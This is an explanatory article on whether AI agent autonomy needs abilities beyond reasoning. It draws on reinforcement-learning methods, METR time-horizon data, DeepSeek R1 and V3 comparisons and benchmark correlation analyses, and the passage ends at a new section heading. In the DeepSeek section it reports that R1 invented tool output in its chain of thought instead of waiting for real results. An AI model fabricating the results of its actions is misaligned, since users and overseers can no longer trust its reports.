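# Does autonomous agency in AI need capabilities beyond general reasoning?

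## What is the difference between reasoning well and acting alone?

Autonomous agency is the ability of an AI system to carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Most such systems run on large language models. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained these models to reason at length before they answer, and over the same period the models have become better at using tools, repairing software and operating computers. Researchers disagree about how the two developments are connected. Some think autonomy follows from good reasoning with almost no extra work, while others think it depends on abilities that need separate training and funding.

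### From language model to reasoning model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Repeating that step produces a sentence, a proof or a computer program. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives the model fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but it trains the model to predict the next token whether or not that token leads to a correct solution.

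Reinforcement learning changes the model's training target to a high score on a task. The model makes several attempts, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a short program that checks the final answer against the known one or runs the code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a run. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the algorithm compared attempts at the same question. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and the layout of the reply, but not on the content of the reasoning. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies had also grown much longer and included checks and fresh starts that nobody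 had written into the training.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The first prominent one was o1, which OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and switch approach when the current one was failing. A person working unsupervised needs much the same habits, which is one reason it is hard to separate reasoning from autonomy.

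### The agent loop

An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and acts again until the task ends. The software that supplies the model's tools, its memory and the loop itself is called the scaffold, or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. For example, suppose an agent has to repair a shop's billing program, which should give 10% off orders of three or more items. In a test with three $10 items, the program returns a total of $30 instead of $27.

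1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the folder where the work takes place, and the user's request to fix the failing test.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. This one asks to run all the tests.
3. The scaffold runs them and appends the output to the prompt. The output names the failing test and gives the two totals.
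4. With the longer prompt as input, the model requests the file that calculates totals. The code in it gives the discount to orders of more than three items, so an order of exactly three misses out.
5. The model requests an edit, and the scaffold changes the file on disk.
6. The model requests the tests again. The billing test passes, but a test of the invoice page, which passed before, now fails. That page had its own patch for three-item orders, so the discount now applies twice.
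7. The model requests the invoice file, deletes the patch and has the tests run once more. They all pass.
8. The model writes an ordinary message with no tool call in it. The scaffold treats this as the end and returns control to the user.

The useful product here is the changed code, which the closing message only reports. A reasoning model could have supplied the correction in one reply, without any loop, if someone had pasted the faulty function into a chat window. But a person would then have had to find the function, apply the change, run the tests and discover the problem with the invoice page.

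Every pass through the loop lengthens the prompt, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. To stay within it, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the accumulated record with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length.

To train a model on work of this kind, developers need an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. For software repair, the environment is a copy of a code repository in which some tests fail, with tools for working on it. The grader runs the tests. Other environments imitate a holiday-rental website or a spreadsheet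 program. AI companies build some environments and buy others, often paying per task. Most mathematics problems need no environment because the model has no tools to use.

### The formal contrast

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, express the difference in the standard notation of reinforcement learning. In answer training, which uses self-contained questions, there is one state, the prompt s₀. The model produces one action a, its reply, and receives one reward r(a). Training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward:

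J = E[ r(a) ]

In agent training the surroundings have a state sₜ at each step t, and the model receives only an observation of it, oₜ = O(sₜ). It takes an action aₜ, and the next state is a draw from a probability distribution P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that the model does not control. The quantity to raise is now a sum over the whole episode:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers can add small rewards for progress, but R is often zero until the task ends.

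| | Answer training | Agent training | In the billing repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, s₀ | sₜ, changing at each step | Every file and running program on the machine |
| Observation | The whole state | oₜ, part of the state | Test output and the files opened so far |
| Action | One reply, a | Many, a₀, a₁, a₂ … | Run tests, open a file, edit it |
| Reward | r(a), straight after the reply | R(sₜ, aₜ), often only at the end | 1 if all tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 |

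The number of steps a task takes depends on what counts as a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts each token of an answer as an action, so a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000 actions. Each of those actions only adds a token to the text, and the model has all of that text as input. But when an agent runs a command, the next state depends on files and other people's software that may never appear in the prompt.

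This makes agents harder to train. Zhang puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If the only reward comes at the end of a failed episode, a wrong command on turn 3 and dozens of sound ones after it receive the same penalty. Working out which action caused the failure is the credit assignment problem, and Zhang proves that the record of an episode may not contain enough information to solve it. To illustrate the proof with an invented example, suppose a server hangs in half of all runs, the agent restarts it in exactly those runs, and every run succeeds. The log shows the restarts but not the hanging. Perhaps the restarts rescued those runs and would have been harmless in the others, in which case restarting raises the success rate by one half on average. Or perhaps the hanging never mattered and a restart would have ruined the other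 runs, in which case restarting lowers the rate by one half. The log is identical in both cases. Developers can find out which is true by restoring a saved copy of the environment and continuing with and without a restart, but this takes time and infrastructure.

Autonomy can be harder to train without being a different ability from reasoning. But if a model had already acquired it through other training, developers could avoid most of this difficulty.

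### Which abilities are supposed to be extra?

Surveys of the field classify the abilities differently. Zhang, Geng and colleagues list planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, self-improvement and perception, with reasoning as one item among six. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning as the central mechanism behind the rest. They write the agent's behaviour as a product of two probabilities:

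π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π_reason(zₜ | hₜ) × π_exec(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here hₜ is the history so far, zₜ is the model's written thought and aₜ is its action. The first factor covers what the model thinks, and the second covers what it does given that thought. One network computes both, so the formula is compatible with either view of autonomy. The dispute is over how much the second factor still needs to improve once the first is good. Five abilities are often proposed as what is still missing.

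Tool calling means writing a request that the scaffold can execute. Choosing the tool and its inputs looks like ordinary inference, and the format is easy to learn. *Agentic RL*, an overview of training methods, covers an experiment called ToRL, in which researchers gave a pretrained model a code interpreter and a prompt encouraging its use, then trained it on competition mathematics. Rewarding correct answers was enough to raise the share of problems the model solved by writing code from 40% to 80% within 100 steps. This suggests the skill is easy to acquire, though the model did practise with the tool. Even the boundary between a thought and a tool call is partly a convention. *what is reasoning*, a 2026 blog post, reports that some older models, with their thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into command-line calls whose output was not used.

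Unlike exam questions, which usually contain everything needed to answer them, work tasks seldom come with all the necessary information, so an agent has to seek what is missing, such as the contents of a file it has not opened. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) argues that a model reasoning only in its own text is not grounded in the outside world. But working out which missing fact would settle a problem is itself reasoning in the ordinary sense, as when a doctor chooses a blood test.

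Error recovery, which means noticing that a step failed and repairing it or changing course, is the capability most plausibly already part of reasoning, because OpenAI describes o1 as doing nearly the same thing. But errors in actions can be harder to undo and to detect. A model can abandon a bad line in a chain of thought after wasting some tokens, while a deleted file stays deleted. In the billing repair, a test result revealed a problem that the model could not have found by rereading its earlier reasoning.

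Long tasks also require an agent to keep track of what it has done and what remains. Writing a 30,000-token proof requires something similar, because an assumption made at the start must still hold at the end. But an agent's record can outgrow its context window, and success then depends partly on how well the scaffold condenses that record. Some of the ability to keep track may therefore come from the scaffold rather than the model.

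Of the candidate capabilities, operating a screen looks least like reasoning. The model has to locate a button in an image and click in the right place, and training on internet text gives it little practice at either. But guessing what an unfamiliar menu does is inference, and some tasks don't require the model to interpret an image. In some of the environments that Barber and Denain describe, the agent receives a web page as structured text and names the element to click.

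### Two views of where autonomy comes from

Before 2022 researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately, as Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) noted when they introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions. The first author, Shunyu Yao, later gave one of the fullest statements of the transfer view, which holds that better general reasoning brings autonomy with little extra effort. In *The Second Half* (2025), Yao recalled training a language model in 2019 to play text adventure games. It took millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to the next. Yao argued that people can play a new game right away because they can think between moves. They might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, and that weapons may be in locked chests. Thinking, which Yao called "a strange kind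 of action", changes nothing in the game but lets a model apply what it learned from text to a situation it never trained on. *o1 a technical primer* contains a more speculative version of this view, in which agency is prediction plus decision-making, and a model gets the first from pretraining and the second from o1-style training.

Yao also conceded that pretraining prepared models less well for controlling computers than for conversation. The separate-skills view builds on such gaps and holds that autonomy depends on abilities that need separate training and funding. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed to a supply chain of firms building environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. People do not practice every program they might use, so companies' purchases of these environments suggest that models generalize poorly. *reinforcement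 learning agency and taste*, an essay on how such training works, proposes a mechanism: training shapes only what the model itself did in the rewarded attempts. A model that has only answered questions would have had no practice at looking things up or undoing damage. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other capabilities, though a founder in that business benefits if customers believe this.

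Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei answered that the environments are not meant to teach every skill. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text generalized badly, while models trained on a broad sample of the internet generalized well. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize better in the same way as the range of tasks widens. If he is right, heavy spending on environments is not evidence that each skill needs its own environment. Mathematics alone might still not have been enough, because the breadth Amodei describes includes the agent tasks.

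DeepSeek-R1 offers evidence for both sides. At its release in January 2025, it was among the best models at reasoning but could not use a search engine or a calculator. Its developers also reported no huge gain in software engineering over DeepSeek-V3, the company's instruction-trained model built on the same pretrained base. They explained that slow evaluations had kept them from applying much reinforcement learning in that area. Strong reasoning was not enough to produce these abilities. But the developers thought an environment for tool use was "not hard to build" and expected to add tool use in the next version.

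### Three questions that often run together

People often conflate three questions when they argue about AI autonomy: whether models that reason better also act better alone, whether training one ability improves the other, and whether anyone can pay for the two separately. Answering yes to one question does not settle the others.

Researchers can test whether the two abilities go together by comparing many models' scores on reasoning tests and agent tests, preferably with the same scaffold for every model. A strong correlation would not show why they go together, since a company with more computing power and better data may train its models for each kind of test and do well on both. Models that are strong on one kind of test and weak on the other are more informative.

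Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether training a model to reason also makes it better at acting alone, and vice versa. They would train one copy of a model only on self-contained questions and another only on agent tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each. They would then give both kinds of test to these two copies and to a third with no further training. They would also have to make sure that the question-trained copy didn't fail agent tasks merely because the tool-call format was new to it. DeepSeek's published checkpoints provide some rough evidence. Across a stage of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, the AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 39.6% to 44.6%. The evidence is rough because there was no untouched copy for comparison and the training included programming problems.

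Determining whether paying for better reasoning also pays for autonomy requires knowing what developers buy, how each purchase affects reasoning and agent scores, and whether any developer has obtained one ability without the other. Patel infers weak transfer from the fact that developers buy the two kinds of training separately, but a company would also buy agent training if reasoning supplied most of an agent's ability and the rest was valuable. A funder who wanted only better reasoning would then still be paying for a good deal of autonomy. Some purchases can't be assigned to one ability, because a task such as fixing a failing test in a repository rewards both the diagnosis and the commands.

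## How much did reasoning models improve at agent tasks?

The most widely quoted measure of AI autonomy is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. It is the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The best agents' time horizon rose from about ten minutes in spring 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later. The first reasoning models appeared about halfway through that period, but developers were also improving their agent training and scaffolds, so the timing alone doesn't show that reasoning caused the rise.

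### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Software scores every task.

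METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. METR counts only the successful attempts, which on the longer tasks were 286 of 558. It rates each task at the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks with no human times, METR relied on its researchers' estimates.

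Each agent then attempts each task about eight times. METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(success) = σ( (log h − log t) × β )

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

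A hypothetical agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task. Using natural logarithms, log 60 − log 12 is 1.61, 0.86 × 1.61 is 1.38, and σ(1.38) is 80%. On a five-hour task, the difference in logarithms is −1.61, so the chance is 20%. Real agents' curves are about this steep. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

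A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

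The human times are also for people who are skilled but new to the project. When METR tested its agents on faults in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. An agent with a one-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced maintainer does in a few minutes.

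### From ten minutes to a working week

These are the approximate 50% horizons from METR's original task suite:

| Model | Release | Long chain of thought | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | No | 28 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Optional | 54 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 92 minutes |
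| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 minutes |

The o3 figure depends on the version of the analysis. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites 92 minutes from METR's report on GPT-5, while Kwa and colleagues put o3 at around 110 minutes.

OpenAI's o1 had about four times the horizon of GPT-4o. But the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached three times GPT-4o's horizon without a long reasoning mode. Reasoning models also differed widely. According to the tdko thread, METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released after o1, compared with about 90 minutes for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The poster had expected a better result from a model that was otherwise so good.

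The time-horizon scale exaggerates some of these differences. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. An agent that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs to improve only modestly to do 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold increase. Most of the gap between the horizons of GPT-4o and o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so o1's fourfold longer horizon overstates how much better it was.

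Horizons kept growing after GPT-5, and METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

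*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published in November 2026, used a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The human completion times in METR's new suite are mostly estimates. METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment, and agents did much worse on them. In one, models had to design a test of AI abilities that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs good enough.

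The suite may also overstate how well agents do ordinary work. Faisal reports a calculation that the writer Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon on the companies' real tasks is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 times as long for OpenAI and 33 times as long for Google.

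The overall trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An individual horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. That error would shift all the models together, so it matters less for comparing them.

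### o1 against a model without long reasoning

Two other models from the same period were tested on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults on which DeepSeek tested R1. OpenAI reported a score of about 41% for o1 in its system card, the safety report released with the model, and Anthropic reported 49% for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, o1 was far ahead, with 74% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16%. If agents mostly needed skill at hard self-contained problems, o1 should have been well ahead on the software faults too.

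OpenAI and Anthropic used different scaffolds. OpenAI ran o1 through Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps in which the model locates the faulty code and then proposes repairs. Anthropic gave its model a command line and a file editor and let it decide what to do next. o1 therefore had less chance to investigate, and its score rose to about 49% with a later OpenAI scaffold. At that score, the two models repaired software about equally well, even though o1 was much better at mathematics.

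METR's tests had a milder version of the same problem. METR ran most models in one standard scaffold but slightly modified it for o1 and its early version, o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. That change may account for some of the 11-minute difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the table.

Comparing only OpenAI's models removes the differences between companies. GPT-4o scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, so o1's 41% was a gain of eight points. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it had trained to program and follow instructions better but which does not write a long chain of thought. OpenAI reported a score of 55%, 22 points above GPT-4o and more than twice the gain from o1's reasoning. The scaffold had also changed, so not all of the 22 points came from training.

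o3 was a much larger step than o1, scoring 69% on SWE-bench Verified and more than doubling o1's time horizon. It was also a different kind of model. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that it had trained o3 to use tools through reinforcement learning, including when to use them. o3 had therefore practised acting as well as reasoning, and OpenAI has not published a version with only one kind of training. From o3 onwards, the horizons of OpenAI's reasoning models measure the two together.

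### Two DeepSeek models from one base

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks R1's large-scale reasoning training. They came out less than a month apart, and neither seems to have had much training as an agent. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports that V3 tended to behave like a chatbot and sometimes repeated a failing action many times.

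METR tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3 on tasks that no model can finish in one reply, such as attacking a deliberately vulnerable website or setting up a server. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* gives R1 a 50% horizon of slightly over 35 minutes and V3 one of slightly under 33. The V3 report had estimated V3's horizon at about 30 minutes, on a somewhat larger set of tasks. These figures come from an earlier task set, so they aren't comparable with the horizons in the table.

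The gain was just as small on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. With 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. V3 had matched an expert at the 24th percentile with eight hours. METR judged the two models roughly equal and was surprised that the chain of thought had not helped more.

R1 had improved a lot on other tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, it beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and by 38 on Codeforces, both of which use problems from programming contests. It gained only seven points on SWE-bench Verified and three on Aider-Polyglot, which tests editing code in several programming languages. All four tests involve writing code, so the difference can't be that R1 learned mathematics at the expense of programming. But a model working in a repository first has to find the relevant code, which it doesn't have to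 do in a contest.

METR named several reasons for caution about its R1 result:

- R1 did not support function calling, the built-in format for tool requests. METR had it write commands in marked blocks of text instead, and R1 sometimes wrote none or several when the instructions asked for one.
- METR deleted R1's chain of thought from the history after each turn. The model could see its earlier commands and their output, but not why it had chosen them.
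- METR made only a moderate effort at elicitation, which means adjusting the scaffold to get the best out of a model. Less than a week of this work had already improved R1 noticeably.

These problems may well have lowered R1's score, but they explain less of the small gap between R1 and V3. METR also had V3 write commands in text blocks instead of using function calling. It deleted R1's reasoning because doing so, together with changing the command format, improved results on practice tasks. V3 received only basic elicitation, less than R1 did. R1 was also allowed 8 million tokens per attempt, compared with V3's 2 million, although it used many of them second-guessing itself.

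The scaffold may also have made the benefit of R1's training look smaller than it would have in a bare loop. METR ran both models in Triframe, which asks the model for a plan, then for six possible commands, then for two ratings of each command, and runs the command with the highest average. These steps supply some of the deliberation that a reasoning model does unprompted. V3 had done badly in a simpler scaffold and improved significantly in Triframe.

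METR contrasted the result with the much larger gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Fithian's analysis offers a partial explanation. GPT-4o's horizon was below 30 minutes, a range where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. V3 was already at the top of that range, where the same gain would lengthen it less. But this can't explain the flat result on RE-Bench or the seven-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, because neither score depends on the human-time scale.

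METR's reviewers saw R1 write a tool call in its chain of thought and then make up the output instead of waiting for the scaffold to run the call. R1's reinforcement learning had rewarded it for working from question to answer in one unbroken text, which may have led to this behavior. R1 was also poor at recovering from its own mistakes. METR speculated, as it had about V3, that basic training for agency could significantly improve R1's performance. DeepSeek trained its later models as agents.

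The comparison therefore shows that reasoning training added little to a model that was not yet a competent agent. It doesn't show whether reasoning helps more once a model can handle tools reliably. If an agent's success is roughly the product of how well it chooses and how well it executes, as in the formula from Liu and colleagues, then better choices raise success only slightly when execution is poor, and more as execution improves.

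### The same model with thinking on and off

Many newer models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, which allows a more direct test of reasoning's effect on models that already have agent training. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported 75% on SWE-bench Verified with thinking and 53% without. This 22-point gain is about three times the gap between R1 and V3, which fits the idea that reasoning helps more when a model has agent training.

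Anthropic's models did not show the same benefit. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published the higher of each model's scores with and without extended thinking, its long reasoning mode. The published scores on mathematics and science questions came from runs with extended thinking, but those on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4 reached 72.5%, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, came from runs without it.

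The effect can also vary within a single test. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, in which the model plays a customer-service agent that must follow a company's rules while looking up and changing bookings or orders. Extended thinking raised its success rate on airline tasks from roughly a third to about two fifths, but made almost no difference on retail tasks, where the model already succeeded nearly four times in five. The largest improvement on airline tasks came from a tool that only let the model write down a thought between actions. With an example of how to use it, the success rate rose to well over half. At the time, extended thinking took place before the model began its response, and therefore before it saw any tool results.

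This suggests one reason for the difference between the companies. A Claude model with extended thinking switched off can still write a few sentences between tool calls, much as in ReAct, so it does some reasoning as new information arrives. OpenAI's models do most of their reasoning in the separate chain of thought and may lose more without it. A commenter in the tdko thread also described GPT-5 with and without thinking as two models of the same size and cost. If that is right, differences in training may also affect the GPT-5 comparison.

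More reasoning does not always make an agent more accurate. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. In most comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not raise accuracy. One possible reason is that agents use up their token budget sooner when they reason longer at each step.

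Switching thinking off also leaves the effects of reasoning training in place, because that training changed the model's weights. A 2026 test shows how much ability a model can retain when it answers questions with no written chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon under that condition somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The same project had earlier forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra showed clear gains on puzzles that require one inference after another, which earlier models needed a chain of thought to solve.

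Each question took a single reply, so the result can't be compared with Astra's working week on agent tasks to measure what thinking contributes. But it does affect how to read the Claude scores, because Opus 4 without extended thinking was still a model that Anthropic had trained to reason. Its 72.5% shows that an agent can repair software without a long chain of thought while it works, but doesn't show that it would have learned to do so without reasoning training.

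### How much of the gain belongs to reasoning

On SWE-bench Verified, o1 scored eight points higher than GPT-4o, and R1 scored seven points higher than V3. Reasoning training was the main known difference within each pair, but OpenAI has not disclosed how else o1 and GPT-4o differ, so the similarity of the two gains may be partly luck. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 69%, 36 points above GPT-4o, so o1's gain was less than a quarter of o3's. The rest came from some mixture of tool training, better scaffolds, other changes to the models, and further reasoning training, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

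The pace of progress gives another estimate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimates that METR's horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, but were doubling about every 135 days in 2025. That is 1.7 doublings a year at the older rate and 2.7 at the newer one. If the older sources of progress continued at the same pace, the new methods added one doubling, or a little over a third of the year's doublings. That third includes the effects of reinforcement learning on agent tasks as well as on reasoning. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but noted that progress had involved no very large jumps.

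The speed-up was also uneven, which we would not expect if it came from better general reasoning. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent training has not focused on that setup. However, it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest speed-up.

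On this evidence, training a model to reason at length, with nothing else changed, accounts for a small part of the rise in agent scores up to o3. It could contribute considerably more in models that also have agent training, as GPT-5's 22-point gain suggests. In those models, though, the gain depends on both kinds of training, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much is due to each.

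## Do scores on reasoning tests predict scores on agent tests?

Scores on reasoning tests predict scores on agent tests to a large extent. Language models usually rank in a similar order on science or mathematics questions as they do on agent tasks. It is much harder to say why, because developers improve their models at nearly everything from one year to the next, and even unrelated abilities would rise together.

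### How similar are the rankings?

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks suit this purpose because a gain from 90% to 95% on a nearly solved test may mean something quite different from a gain from 5% to 10% on a hard one.

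Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks in its database (15, according to a more detailed account on the same page) and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. However, none of the categories is for agent tasks, so the 0.68 isn't a correlation between reasoning and agency scores. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

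Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared scores on 12 benchmarks from the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests in the same way. The comparison used 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including command-line jobs, requests from bank customers and professional assignments. Most of the others test knowledge, science or the ability to follow instructions. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. If work tasks relied heavily on an extra ability that only some of these models had, the work benchmarks should have correlated noticeably more strongly with one another.

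### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. It then finds the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If all the tests measured the same ability, the first component would account for almost all the variation in scores.

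Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written by Greg Burnham in 2025, applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The first component, which Burnham called general capability, captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.28 for a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software faults. Many models had taken only some of the tests, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

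Another component was just about large enough to stand out from what random data would produce. These were its main weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
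| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and included both reasoning models (GPT-5 and o4-mini) and non-reasoning models (three GPT-4o models). The component therefore seems to reflect which company made a model more than whether it is a reasoning model.

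Some of this pattern has lasted. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, using a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

predicted score = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. To get a mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes it estimated from all the benchmarks and re-estimates C_m from the mathematics scores alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better at software than expected from their general index. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indices, on a scale where 20 points separate Claude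 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

### Deep and contingent worlds

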